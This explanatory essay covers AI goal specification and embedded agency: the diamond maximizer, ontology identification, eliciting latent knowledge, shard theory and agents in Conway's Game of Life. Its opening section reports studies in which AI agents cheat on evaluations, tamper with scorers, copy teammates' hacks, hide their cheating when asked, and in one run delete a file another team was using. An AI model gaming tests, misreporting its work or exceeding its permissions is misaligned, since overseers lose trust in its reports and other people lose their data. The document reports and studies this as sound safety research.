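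Newer models also do this, but at very different rates. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most didn't admit it when asked. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 8.0% and 18.6% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough because each variant was run only five times. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%.

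These rates depend on what the testers count and what they can detect. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The US standards agency NIST also looks for "solution contamination", in which an agent finds an answer it was not supposed to have, and warns that its reviewers may have missed some cases. Efroni avoids part of this difficulty by seeding the tasks with hacks that a program can reliably detect.

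The chess case is the closest to the delusion box. In both, a score depends on a record that is meant to represent something else, and the agent can write to that record. But the deluded agent changes its own observations, while o3 changed the chess program's input. A model that rigs a test can still have accurate information about the state of its work. Several things that testers count as cheating, such as deleting another team's file or looking up an answer, involve no false record.

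Ring and Orseau's agent would always use the delusion box because it calculates that this brings the most reward. A language model usually receives no reward during a task, so whatever makes it cheat comes from its earlier training and from what it reads as it works.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how what agents read affects whether they cheat, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

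Most of Vaid's agents copied even a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. An agent that cared only about its score would copy only cheats that worked, so some of this behaviour looks more like imitation than like the calculation in the delusion box. A fix designed for a reward maximizer may not stop it.

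## The diamond maximizer and what a goal refers to

An agent with a delusion box pursues something it observes, so it can succeed by changing its observations. One remedy is to give the agent a goal about the world itself, such as making diamonds. The diamond maximizer is a toy problem about how to write down such a goal, which is hard even though a chemist can define diamond in one sentence.

### A goal with almost everything else removed

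Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an article on a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky started for discussing AI safety, asks for a program that, on an unrealistically large computer, would make about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way, so 1,000 such atoms for ten years have the same utility as 10,000 for one year.

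The diamond maximizer is a useful test problem because its goal is simple and its computer is enormous. If researchers still can't write the program, the cause can't be the complexity of human values or a lack of computing power. But the computer is a physical object in a world that may contain other intelligent agents, so several of the earlier puzzles apply here too. Arbital therefore describes an "unreflective" version as well. Its agent is dualistic, with a computer that nothing in the world can damage, and it never meets anything that predicts or resembles it.

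| Difficulty | Diamond maximizer | Unreflective version |
|---|---|---|
| Complex human values | removed | removed |
| Limited computing power | removed | removed |
| Reasoning about its own hardware and successors | remains | removed |
| Newcomb-like problems | remains | removed |
| Logical uncertainty | remains | removed |
| Tying the goal to the world-model | remains | remains |

The last row is ontology identification, the problem of tying a goal to the right things in a world-model whose basic terms may change. In this literature, an ontology is the set of basic things a world-model contains, such as atoms or quantum fields. According to Arbital, ontology identification is plausibly the main difficulty left in the unreflective version.

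### Ways to point at a diamond

The simplest attempt replaces AIXI's reward with diamonds. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why this doesn't work. The programs that serve as AIXI's hypotheses have no fixed meaning apart from their inputs and outputs. One of them might contain a model of every atom on Earth, but there is no general rule for finding the atoms in it. A programmer can therefore reward AIXI only for what it observes. If the reward is for pictures of diamonds, AIXI can put pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam.

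The programmer could instead allow only hypotheses that describe the world as a collection of atoms. Suppose someone who knows about atoms but not about nuclei builds such an agent, which Arbital calls AIXI-atomic. Each hypothesis lists every atom, its type and the atoms it is bonded to, with carbon as type 6. The goal is to have as many type-6 atoms as possible bonded to exactly four others of type 6. A short program can now count the diamond in any future the agent considers. The trouble starts when the agent studies physics:

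1. Our universe is not made of indivisible atoms, so none of the agent's hypotheses describes it directly.
2. The agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics, and needs a hypothesis that predicts them.
3. The simplest one available is a universe of indivisible atoms that contains a gigantic computer. The computer simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam.
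4. In that hypothesis, what we call diamonds are only data in the computer. The real diamonds, by the agent's definition, are somewhere outside it.
5. So the agent tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the supposed computer, and nobody can say what it will do in our world.

Letting the agent believe in quantum universes wouldn't help if its utility function couldn't identify carbon in them. Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure that it lives in a quantum universe, but gives all such universes a utility of 50. Those universes then add the same amount to the expected utility of every action, so its choice depends only on the other 0.0001%. It acts exactly as it would if it thought quantum universes were impossible, and in effect cares only about carbon atoms that have no parts.

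A person who wanted diamonds would simply decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding". Programming the agent with today's physics would avoid this particular failure, but people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet discover something more fundamental.

A realistic agent would probably run into this problem long before it discovered new physics. It would think of an aeroplane as having wings for aerodynamics and as made of atoms for chemistry. If it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, a goal written in terms of the old representation could stop referring to anything, even though the agent's beliefs about physics hadn't changed.

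A third approach is to search the agent's model for something that resembles a diamond. The search program might look for things that contain six of one part and six of another, and that bond to four similar things in a tetrahedron. It could run again whenever the model changed. But this only works if such a search makes sense in the model, and AIXI's programs don't guarantee that it will. In Arbital's extreme example, a program predicts AIXI's observations by simulating a universe where a superintelligent civilization evolves, then has that civilization make the predictions. The search program would have to read the civilization's thoughts to find the diamonds.

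The programmer could allow only hypotheses in a more readable form, such as networks of causes and effects, and define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This may still fail, because a network can simulate another program that makes the actual predictions. A picture also has many causes, including the camera and anyone who tampers with it.

When the search finds several candidates, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant. But then it has to find the programmers in its model, and if they are defined as being made of carbon atoms, it faces the same problem again.

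### Carrying a goal from one model to another

A candidate formula for utility rebinding already existed for very small models, although according to Arbital nobody has one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent replaces its world-model and its goal no longer has a definite meaning. De Blanc's method translates the states of the new model into states of the old one and gives each new state the utility of its translation.

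The models have a finite number of states. For each action *a*, a matrix *T*ᵃ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix *A* gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe in each state. The old model has the subscript 0 and the new one has the subscript 1. A translation *f* turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second translation *g* goes the other way. The method looks for the *f* and *g* that minimize this total:

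$$\sum_a D(T_1^a \,\|\, g\,T_0^a f) + \sum_a D(T_0^a \,\|\, f\,T_1^a g) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 f) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 g)$$

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of predictions differs from another and is zero when they agree. The first term compares two predictions of what an action does in the new model. One is made directly in the new model, and the other is made by translating the state into the old model, predicting the result there and translating it back. The second term makes the same comparison with the models swapped, and the last two compare predicted observations.

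Here is a small invented example. An agent watches a table through a camera. In its old model the table either holds a diamond (utility 1) or is empty (utility 0). The agent can wait, which changes nothing, or sweep the table clear. It then learns that carbon comes in different isotopes, so its new model has three states: a carbon-12 diamond, a carbon-14 diamond and an empty table. The two diamonds look the same on camera, and sweeping removes either one. The best translations are:

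$$f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad g = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column shows where one state goes. Under *f*, both kinds of diamond become "diamond". Under *g*, "diamond" becomes carbon-12 or carbon-14 with equal probability. If the table holds a carbon-12 diamond and the agent waits, the new model gives a probability of 1 that it will still hold a carbon-12 diamond. Going through the old model gives a probability of one half, a mismatch of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The carbon-14 diamond adds another bit. All the other predictions agree, so the total is 2 bits, and every other pair of translations has a higher total. Both diamonds get a utility of 1, as most people would expect.

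Now suppose the third state is a glass copy instead of a carbon-14 diamond. It looks the same on camera and sweeping removes it, so every number stays the same and the agent values the glass as much as a diamond. De Blanc wanted the translation to depend only on the structure of the models, not the names of their states. That way, nobody needs to understand the new model. But the method can use only the distinctions that the old model's predictions support, and the programmers may have meant more than that by "diamond".

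De Blanc tested the method on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right end, then learns there are five. Ten runs of a computer search for a way to match the two models gave several different answers. The best run matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and matched the new centre position to each of the two old middle positions with probability of about one half. With this matching, the agent still wants to stand at the right end.

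De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. It also requires both models to have the same actions and observations, and it always produces a translation, even when the goal no longer refers to anything. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives the example of an agent whose task is to find the sister of someone who has no sister. Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for several problems, some much harder than others. A longer corridor is an easy case because the new model only adds detail to the old one.

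### The guarded diamond

A commenter on Arbital's article objects that the whole problem may be "an artifact of the toy example". Making diamonds looks so easy that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. The commenter thinks this approach is almost as hopeless for diamonds as it is for real goals, which nobody expects to specify this way. A system that learned from experience what "diamond" refers to could presumably use the same ability to work out what the word refers to under a new physical theory.

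The best test of this objection is a case in which nobody defines diamond. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical system with a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show and a planner that picks actions whose predicted results look good. In the main example, the system guards a diamond in a vault. Some plans would keep the diamond safe, while others would let a thief take it and make the cameras show it still in place. The model may represent the theft internally, since it has to track what the thief does, but its predicted video shows the diamond in place either way.

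The developers therefore train a "reporter", a second program that reads those internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. Two different reporters would answer correctly in all of these cases. One translates what the model represents about the diamond, and the other works out what a person watching the video would say. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, which is when the developers most need a correct answer.

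ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which it says is closely related to ontology identification. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, about a contest for solutions, says that all the report's counterexamples rely on a mismatch between the two models' basic terms. So learning from examples saves the developers from having to write a definition, but it doesn't remove the problem, because their examples fit more than one meaning.

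The problem may arise without this mismatch. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. In one example, an agent is trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn to predict what the engineer would say. It will then approve code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

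Friedl and colleagues prove two results about agents that do as well as possible on the training objective. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every such agent ends up predicting the engineer's verdict instead of giving its own best guess. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that predicts the verdict. The second result doesn't establish how often this happens. It also assumes that the training method doesn't favor some agents over others that perform equally well, so a method that inspected an agent's internal workings might avoid the problem. Together, they show that part of the difficulty with the guarded diamond has nothing to do with ontologies, because an agent that shares all our concepts can still learn to tell us what we would believe.

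### Whether a machine could extend our concepts

*Implications of automated ontology identification* examines what would follow if someone found a general method for building honest reporters. It requires the method to produce a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although the reporter may wrongly answer "no". The reporter must also correctly answer "yes" in at least one case that people couldn't label themselves.

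These demands are stronger than they look, because the method can be applied repeatedly. Each new "yes" is certain to be right, so the developers can add it to the training data, train a new prediction model and look for another reporter. If they can always find a suitable prediction model, they should be able to repeat these steps until a reporter answers every case of the question correctly, even though they began with a small set of easy examples.

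According to the post, this is suspicious because people extend their concepts partly based on what they care about. Suppose a robot surgeon turns a dog into its exact mirror image. All its organs work, but its molecules are also reversed, so it can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. A reporter that called the dog healthy would mislead the dog's owner. If the vault's machinery turned the diamond into its mirror image, nobody would mind, and the diamond would still be in the vault. To treat the two cases differently, the reporter seems to need information about what people want from dogs and from diamonds. The training data contained only answers to factual questions, so it is unclear where the reporter would get this information.

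Several readers replied that the argument changes its subject. It begins with questions that have a definite answer in every case considered, and ends with cases where the question's meaning is unclear. A reporter could answer the clear cases, including many that people can't check, and say "ambiguous" about the rest. A planner could then choose a future in which the diamond is clearly safe. The post answers that a reporter must understand our values to identify the cases it should call ambiguous.

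I think the readers are right about the guarded diamond. Whether a thief has taken it has a clear answer, even if the video hides that answer. The dog example shows that a reporter may not recognize when a question has stopped being clear. That is a real danger, but the post doesn't establish that no reporter could be cautious enough, and it reports finding no formal proof of impossibility.

### Training an agent to want diamonds

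In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner instead leaves the definition to the agent's own training. He starts with a large network that has already learned about the world from images, text and other data, and so probably has a concept of diamond. The network controls a robot, which first learns to move by imitating people. The trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. If the network already has the concept, the easiest way to improve its score should be to learn a rule like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it".

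Turner calls a learned influence of this kind a "shard". The robot goes on to harder tasks, such as mazes and chess, each with a diamond at the end, so the diamond shard grows stronger as the robot gets cleverer. Eventually the robot understands its own training. If it mostly wants diamonds by then, it will protect that desire, just as the mail robot with a correct forecast kept its goal. Nobody has to decide how pure a diamond must be, because the agent steers towards typical examples. (In Turner's story it doesn't matter if the AI kills everyone, since the only test is whether it ends up with the intended goal.)

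In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares doubts nearly every step. He argues that rewards for approaching diamonds wouldn't teach the robot to think, and that tasks that did teach it to think would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world. Its diamond goal might be several goals, about glittering things or about being close to diamonds. When the robot reflected on these conflicting desires, the diamond shard might not win, even if it had been the strongest until then.

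Turner replied that the robot can have goals besides diamonds and will still protect its desire for diamonds if that desire is the strongest. This works only if the desire is for actual diamonds and still controls the robot's decisions when it starts to reflect. Turner agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly and considered this a main way the plan could fail. Another reader suggested training a million such agents with different settings and studying which came closest, but worried that the agents that seemed best might only be better at lying.

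### Whether diamonds are an easier case

The sceptics disagree about what is wrong with the toy problem. A reader of Arbital's article doubted that making diamonds is much easier than what people really care about. The isotope example partly supports this doubt. An agent whose goal predates the discovery of neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, and Arbital compares this to asking whether chimpanzees count as people. In both cases, learning what something is made of creates borderline cases that the old concept didn't cover.

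But using diamonds lets researchers study how a goal carries over to a new model of the world without also having to decide what is right. Arbital's definition of diamond settles the isotope question by allowing any number of neutrons, and the opposite choice would have done no harm. A definition can't settle the question about chimpanzees as easily, because that answer matters for its own sake.

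Turner objects that the problem introduces a difficulty of its own, because he thinks it is extremely hard and unnatural to make an agent that cares about only one quantity. He would be content with an agent that makes a lot of diamonds among other things. He also calls unlimited computing power a red herring, because it encourages people to imagine an agent that searches every possible plan for the one with the highest score. Such an agent would find any flaw in its definition of diamond. Soares answers that an agent that makes some diamonds doesn't solve the original problem, whose purpose was to learn how to aim a powerful mind reliably at any target.

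Turner's complaint seems right about maximization, which the guarded diamond problem doesn't involve. But ontology identification is still a problem, because his own proposal runs into it. The proposal leaves open what happens when a robot that has learned to value being near diamonds discovers that it is really a program running on many servers at once, since nobody can yet say what "near" would mean to it.

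## Agents and their boundaries in Conway's Game of Life

The robot that runs on many servers raises the question of where an agent begins and ends. Researchers can study this question in the Game of Life, a toy world with fully known laws that the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970.

Life, as its users call it, is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change at the same moment by one local rule. Each cell is alive or dead, and its neighbours are the eight cells around it. At every step:

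- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes alive.
- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

In Conway's Game of Life, someone chooses a starting pattern, and the rules determine everything after that. Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life* lists three common types of pattern: still lifes, which never change; oscillators, which return to their first state; and spaceships, which move across the grid.

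The block is a still life of four live cells in a square. Each of them has three live neighbours and survives. No dead cell next to the block touches more than two live ones, so nothing new appears.

The glider is a spaceship of five live cells:

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
.O..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..O.      O.O.      ..O.      .O..      ..O.
OOO.      .OO.      O.O.      ..OO      ...O
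....      .O..      .OO.      .OO.      .OOO
```

After four steps the same shape stands one cell further down and to the right. By then all five of the original live cells have died, though one is alive again. The arrangement travels without carrying any particular cell along.

The eater is a still life of seven cells that can absorb a glider and repair itself:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
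.O.....    .......    .......    .......    .......
..O....    O.O....    ..O....    .......    .......
OOO....    .OO....    O......    .O.....    .......
.......    .OOO...    .O..O..    .......    .......
...OO..    ...OO..    ....O..    ...OO..    ...OO..
...O...    ...O...    ...O...    ...O...    ...O...
....OOO    ....OOO    ....OOO    ....OOO    ....OOO
......O    ......O    ......O    ......O    ......O
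```

At step 1, two cells come alive that would have stayed dead if either pattern had been alone. At step 2, the eater has lost its corner cell. At step 3, the corner is back, and the one stray cell then dies for lack of neighbours.

Life suits the study of embedded agents because an agent in Life would consist of the same cells as everything around it. The world is deterministic and its rules fit in three lines, so a puzzling result can't be due to unknown physics. The rules don't define gliders or eaters, or where one of them ends. People have used Life patterns to build computers that can run any program, so a reasoning agent could exist there in principle.

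### The control question

In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Alex Flint (2021) imagines a grid of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. You choose the starting state of a square of 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ cells in the top-left corner, which covers only one part in 10²⁰ of the grid. All the other cells start alive or dead at random, and you don't see them before you choose. The control question is whether any choice would make the whole grid look like a smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps.

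Readers quickly found reasons to answer no that had little to do with what Flint wanted to know. Richard Kennaway pointed out that the random part might contain only a copy of your square, in the opposite corner and rotated by a half turn. The rules would preserve the grid's symmetry, so it could never become a smiley face, which lacks that symmetry. Flint now asks only for a pattern that works for at least 99% of random fillings.

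Flint's appendix adds that the target has to be simple and that the result only has to resemble it. These conditions are needed because your square has 2^(10⁴⁰) possible starting states and the grid has 2^(10⁶⁰) possible states, so most states of the grid can't be reached whatever starting state you choose.

A rival machine somewhere in the random part would also be a problem, but probably a rare one. The mathematician Oscar Cunningham gave a rough estimate in the discussion under Flint's post. A particular pattern of *n* cells has a 1/2ⁿ chance of appearing at any given position, and the grid has about 10⁶⁰ positions, so we should expect to find the pattern somewhere only if *n* is below log₂ 10⁶⁰, which is about 199. That many cells make a square of about 14 by 14, which is far too small for an intelligent machine.

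One way to produce the smiley face would be to build an AI in the corner, with sensors, hypotheses about its surroundings and a way to act on them. Flint's "AI hypothesis" is that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through perception, cognition and action that we would recognize as AI-like. An exploding star also affects a huge region, so Flint counts only patterns that could produce any simple shape.

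If the hypothesis is true, we could define AI by its influence instead of its intelligence. Flint sees this as an advantage because tests of intelligence compare what an agent observes with what it does, and a pattern in Life has no fixed channels for observing or acting.

The forum user itaibn0 objected that the task might need an intelligent designer but not an intelligent pattern. A random region of Life soon settles into debris that looks statistically the same everywhere. If some routine can clear that debris, it will work across the whole grid, and the designer can build it in from the start. Similarly, a rocket designed by intelligent people can hit its target without being intelligent itself.

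Flint replied that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly, and yet rearranging it all seems to require something like an AI. According to itaibn0, matter is even only on the largest scales. Smaller scales contain stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is valuable because it can deal with such variety. Vanessa Kosoy made the related point that the designer in Flint's puzzle already knows the rules and the odds, whereas an AI would have to be able to discover them.

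Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued that the randomness makes it just as hard to keep an AI running as to draw the face. Anyone who could protect an AI from the debris could probably build a much simpler machine that draws the face without an AI. Ngo also objected to Flint's use of the word "AI". Flint had said that trees and bacteria also start small and grow in influence, and he saw no fundamental difference between them and future AIs in this respect. He had almost named his claim "the life hypothesis".

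These objections weaken the hypothesis. If a fixed routine can clear the grid, the hypothesis is false in Life, unless "AI-like" covers anything that spreads and builds. If no routine can, an AI would probably fail too, since more thought doesn't help a machine that can't remove what it finds. The hypothesis would be interesting in a world where only something that studies each piece of debris first can clear it.

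### Experiments on clearing debris

Hobbyists worked on this before Flint wrote about it. They call a random starting region "soup" and the small stable and oscillating patterns it leaves behind "ash". In *Life inside the game of life*, a forum thread from about 2013 to 2015, the user itaibn noticed that a stream of gliders had cut a path through leftover soup, and asked whether a self-copying machine could use such paths to spread.

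Itaibn then tested this with a script that fired gliders into settled debris at regular intervals. Firing one every 200 or 1,000 steps cut a path, but firing one every 30 or 100 steps didn't seem to. Some paths reached 10,000 cells. At an interval of 200 steps, each further cell of path took about 20 gliders, so a path of that length would take about 200,000 gliders and 40 million steps, far fewer than the 10⁶⁰ steps that Flint allows.

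Width was the harder problem. Itaibn tried firing 1,000 gliders along one line, then 1,000 along a line one cell over, and so on. This seemed to widen the path at first, but further tests showed that it didn't work. Streams also ran into natural eaters, or set off "crystals", regular growths that extend back towards the source of the gliders. In 2021 Cunningham fired gliders slowly along twenty adjacent lines, hoping that each collision would destroy more debris than it made. Instead, the collisions added debris, which grew in a column back towards the source.

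A machine in Life also can't inspect a patch of debris without touching it. It has to send something in, which may cause an explosion, and detect what comes out. One poster in the thread suggested a probe that sends back a glider only if it meets empty space. The machine would test one cell at a time and go back to clearing whenever the glider failed to return. Someone could design debris that fakes the returning glider, but the poster argued that the method doesn't have to be foolproof, because a self-copying machine would still spread if it failed less than half the time.

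The outlook has improved since then. Dave Greene, a long-standing Life hobbyist, commented on Flint's post that experiments up to October 2021 had made a workable cleaning mechanism look much more likely. Greene thought a very slow machine might draw the smiley face successfully more than 99% of the time. In September 2025 the hobbyist PK22 reported in *Unproven conjectures*, another forum thread, that one or two gliders are enough to destroy any naturally occurring still life.

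That result removes one possible obstacle, since no common piece of debris is indestructible. But the gliders have to arrive from the right directions, so a machine would still have to identify its target or use a barrage that works on nearly everything. In the summer of 2026, PK22 was looking for such a barrage, made of larger spaceships, according to a post in *Construction Challenges and Ideas*. The control question was still open then.

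### Robustness and retargetability

The control question is about extreme influence, but even the eater seems to bring about a particular result. In an earlier essay, Flint defined an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, by Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, turns two parts of this idea into definitions for Life.

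They first need a way to place the same pattern in different surroundings. Let *p* be the pattern that we treat as the agent, and let *c*, the context, be a board that supplies the surroundings. A mask *m* marks the cells that the agent takes over. The combined board is:

$$c_m(p)(i,j) = \begin{cases} p(i,j) & \text{if cell } (i,j) \text{ is in } m \\ c(i,j) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Unless we choose otherwise, the mask consists of the agent's live cells and all the cells that touch them.

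A property is a set of boards, such as all boards that contain a glider. A pattern is *robust* for a property within a set of contexts if combining the pattern with any context in the set gives a board that eventually has the property. A pattern looks more like an optimizer if the set of contexts is larger and the property is narrower. Krakovna and Kumar considered several ways to measure these sizes but didn't settle on one.

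Their main example is the eater. The property is "only the eater is left", and the contexts contain only gliders travelling towards the eater. The collision shown above fits this description. But if the same glider starts one cell further to the left, the glider and the eater destroy each other, and the board is empty at step 8. The eater is therefore robust only if the contexts are limited to gliders on suitable paths.

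A pattern is *retargetable* for a set of goals if there is one set of contexts in which, for each goal, some small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal. A glider gun, which fires gliders at regular intervals, is an example. Each of its four goals is to have a glider in a different quarter of the board. The contexts contain only still lifes that are out of the way of the gun and its four possible lines of fire. To switch goals, we rotate the gun.

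Whether rotating the gun is a small change depends on how we measure it. The rotation takes only a few words to describe, but it can change the state of many of the gun's cells. A computer built in Life is a clearer case, because a small change to its input can change its output.

Krakovna and Kumar suspect that it's hard for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable. If a small change to the input gives a computer a new goal, a stray glider that hits the input may change the goal too.

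The post originally counted the empty board as an optimizer too, because a few isolated live cells scattered on it die and leave it empty again. A later correction points out that every finite pattern is robust by this standard. For example, a block with a lone live cell far away soon becomes a block on its own. The correction adds that such a broad category isn't very interesting.

The mistake is informative because we can trace it. The arrangement of the eater's seven cells explains why its corner grows back, whereas the lone cell dies because of Life's rules, regardless of the block. The definition doesn't distinguish these cases because it requires only that the result comes about.

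The same problem arises outside Life. A commenter imagined two distant planets falling towards each other while people live on Earth. The universe reliably reaches a state in which the planets have collided, whatever the people do, but nobody would call the people optimizers because of that. An obvious fix is to count only disturbances that reach the pattern, but then we have to define where the pattern ends.

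### Where a glider ends

The mask draws a line around the agent to help set up the first board, and has no further role. Another commenter asked whether it follows a glider as the glider moves, and the reply was that it doesn't. Finding the agent again later would take another operation, which Krakovna and Kumar hadn't worked out.

The collision between the glider and the eater shows why that operation would be hard to define. At step 0, the default masks of the two patterns overlap in two dead cells, which are the only cells that come alive at step 1. One has two live neighbours in the glider and one in the eater, and the other has one in the glider and two in the eater, so there is no better reason to assign the pair to one pattern than to the other. If we then draw a mask around each connected group of live cells, we find a single group of 14 cells instead of two patterns.

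The definition of robustness also doesn't determine which pattern is the agent. We can describe the starting board as an eater in a context that contains a glider, or as a glider in a context that contains an eater. Both descriptions give the same board and the same future, so the eater is robust for the property "only the eater is left", and so is the glider in the matching context. Under this definition, the glider achieves its own destruction. We could require the agent to be part of the final result, but then no agent could count as pursuing an outcome in which it no longer exists.

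The cognitive scientist Randall Beer bases a different approach on a theory of living things by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A living cell keeps replacing its molecules, and the processes that do this depend on the molecules they produce. Beer treats the glider as a simple unit of the same kind. Its live cells and the dead cells around them produce the next arrangement, and the cycle repeats every four steps. The surrounding dead cells belong to the unit because the cycle would fail if one of them were alive at the wrong moment.

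This account can follow a moving glider, and it clearly places the glider's end at step 1, when the two extra cells interrupt its cycle. Its result for the eater is odd. If an eater consists of its seven live cells and the dead cells around them, there is an eater at step 0, none at steps 1 and 2, and one again at step 3. We would normally say that the eater was damaged and recovered, but that requires a rule for when a later pattern counts as the same individual, and the rules of Life don't supply one.

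Andrew Critch has proposed defining a boundary, roughly, as something that separates an inside from an outside so that they affect each other only through it. This condition is too easy to satisfy in Life. A cell affects only its neighbours at each step, so a ring one cell wide around any patch of the grid counts as a boundary, even if the patch is empty. Our own physics is also local, and something similar holds for any closed surface over a short enough time. To pick out a glider or a biological cell, we have to add that the thing inside helps to maintain the boundary, which is close to what Beer requires.

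### Findings that depend on the rules

In the discussion of Flint's question, Paul Christiano pointed out that Life lacks two basic features of our physics, conservation laws and reversibility. A glider gun produces new gliders forever without using anything up, whereas builders in our world have to find material and energy. In a reversible system, every state has exactly one possible predecessor. Life is irreversible because an empty board may have been empty one step earlier or may have contained a single live cell.

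If Life's rule were reversible, the answer to the control question would be no. For any choice of square, there are 2^(10⁶⁰ − 10⁴⁰) ways to fill the rest of the grid, and a reversible rule would lead from each of them to a different final state. There are far too few smiley faces for 99% of them. A machine in a reversible world can tidy one region only by moving the disorder somewhere else, as a refrigerator does with heat, so it needs surroundings that are already partly in order. Life's rule is irreversible, so a machine there may be able to erase the debris, and Altair considered this a good reason to expect clearing to be possible. Even a successful smiley face in Life would therefore teach us little about how far an agent's influence can spread in our universe.

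Cunningham suggested that Critters, a reversible automaton that can also contain computers, would be a better test. Any self-copying pattern in Critters would need food. Conway chose Life because its very simple rules produce complexity, but someone who wants to model agents in our world might choose a different automaton.

Some patterns in Life can be present at the start but can never form later. In 1972 Conway offered $50 for settling whether a stable pattern could have no predecessor except itself, apart from nearby debris that dies out. Ilkka Törmä and Ville Salo found one in 2022, according to LifeWiki's *Unique father problem*. It contains a patch of 22 by 28 cells that can be present at one step only if it was present at the step before, so the patch must have been there since the start. The smallest known example, from April 2025, has 154 live cells.

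No agent in Life, however intelligent, could build Törmä and Salo's pattern, because it can appear only where it already was. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* discusses how a few gliders can build enormously complex things, for example by storing a whole blueprint in the distance between one glider and the rest of a machine, but no number of gliders can build this pattern. The pattern lasts forever when left alone, but it isn't robust. If a glider removes a single cell, the pattern is gone for good, whereas the eater can lose its corner and grow it back.

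A world that can contain computers can't necessarily contain everything that computers could control, including machines that copy themselves. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) shows this with an automaton that has a single row of cells, along which "heads" move, reading and writing as they go. One head can carry out any computation. But each head leaves an arrow on every cell it visits, and a head stops immediately if it reaches another's arrows or comes too close to another head. The heads therefore can't pass on information, which a machine would have to do to make a working copy of itself.

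Cotler and colleagues count a pattern as self-copying only if it is bounded, changes over at least two steps, and gives rise to any number of copies that go through the same changes. This excludes patterns that merely spread. They also describe a stronger ability than computing, the ability to simulate every other automaton with the same number of dimensions, cell region by cell region. Automata with this ability can always support self-copying patterns. Life has it, so the new result does not rule out Flint's machine. But the result shows that the existence of computers in Life is not enough to make such a machine possible.

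Cotler and colleagues also needed a way to tell whether an automaton is computing at all. Someone has to translate the input into a pattern of cells and the final pattern back into an answer. If the translation can be as complicated as we like, it can perform the whole computation itself, and we could credit almost any system with any computation. They therefore require the translation to be simpler than the computation.

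David Abel and colleagues argued in 2025 that agency depends on a frame of reference. On their view, whether a system is an agent depends on where we draw its boundary, which events we count as its own actions, and what we accept as a goal and as adapting to circumstances. Work by Alex Lewandowski and colleagues from the same year supports part of this view. They modelled an embedded agent as an automaton running inside a universal computer, and proved that it is equivalent to an agent that exchanges signals with an infinitely large world of which it sees only a part. The same system can therefore be described either as embedded or as having inputs and outputs, once somebody has decided which part of the computation is the agent.

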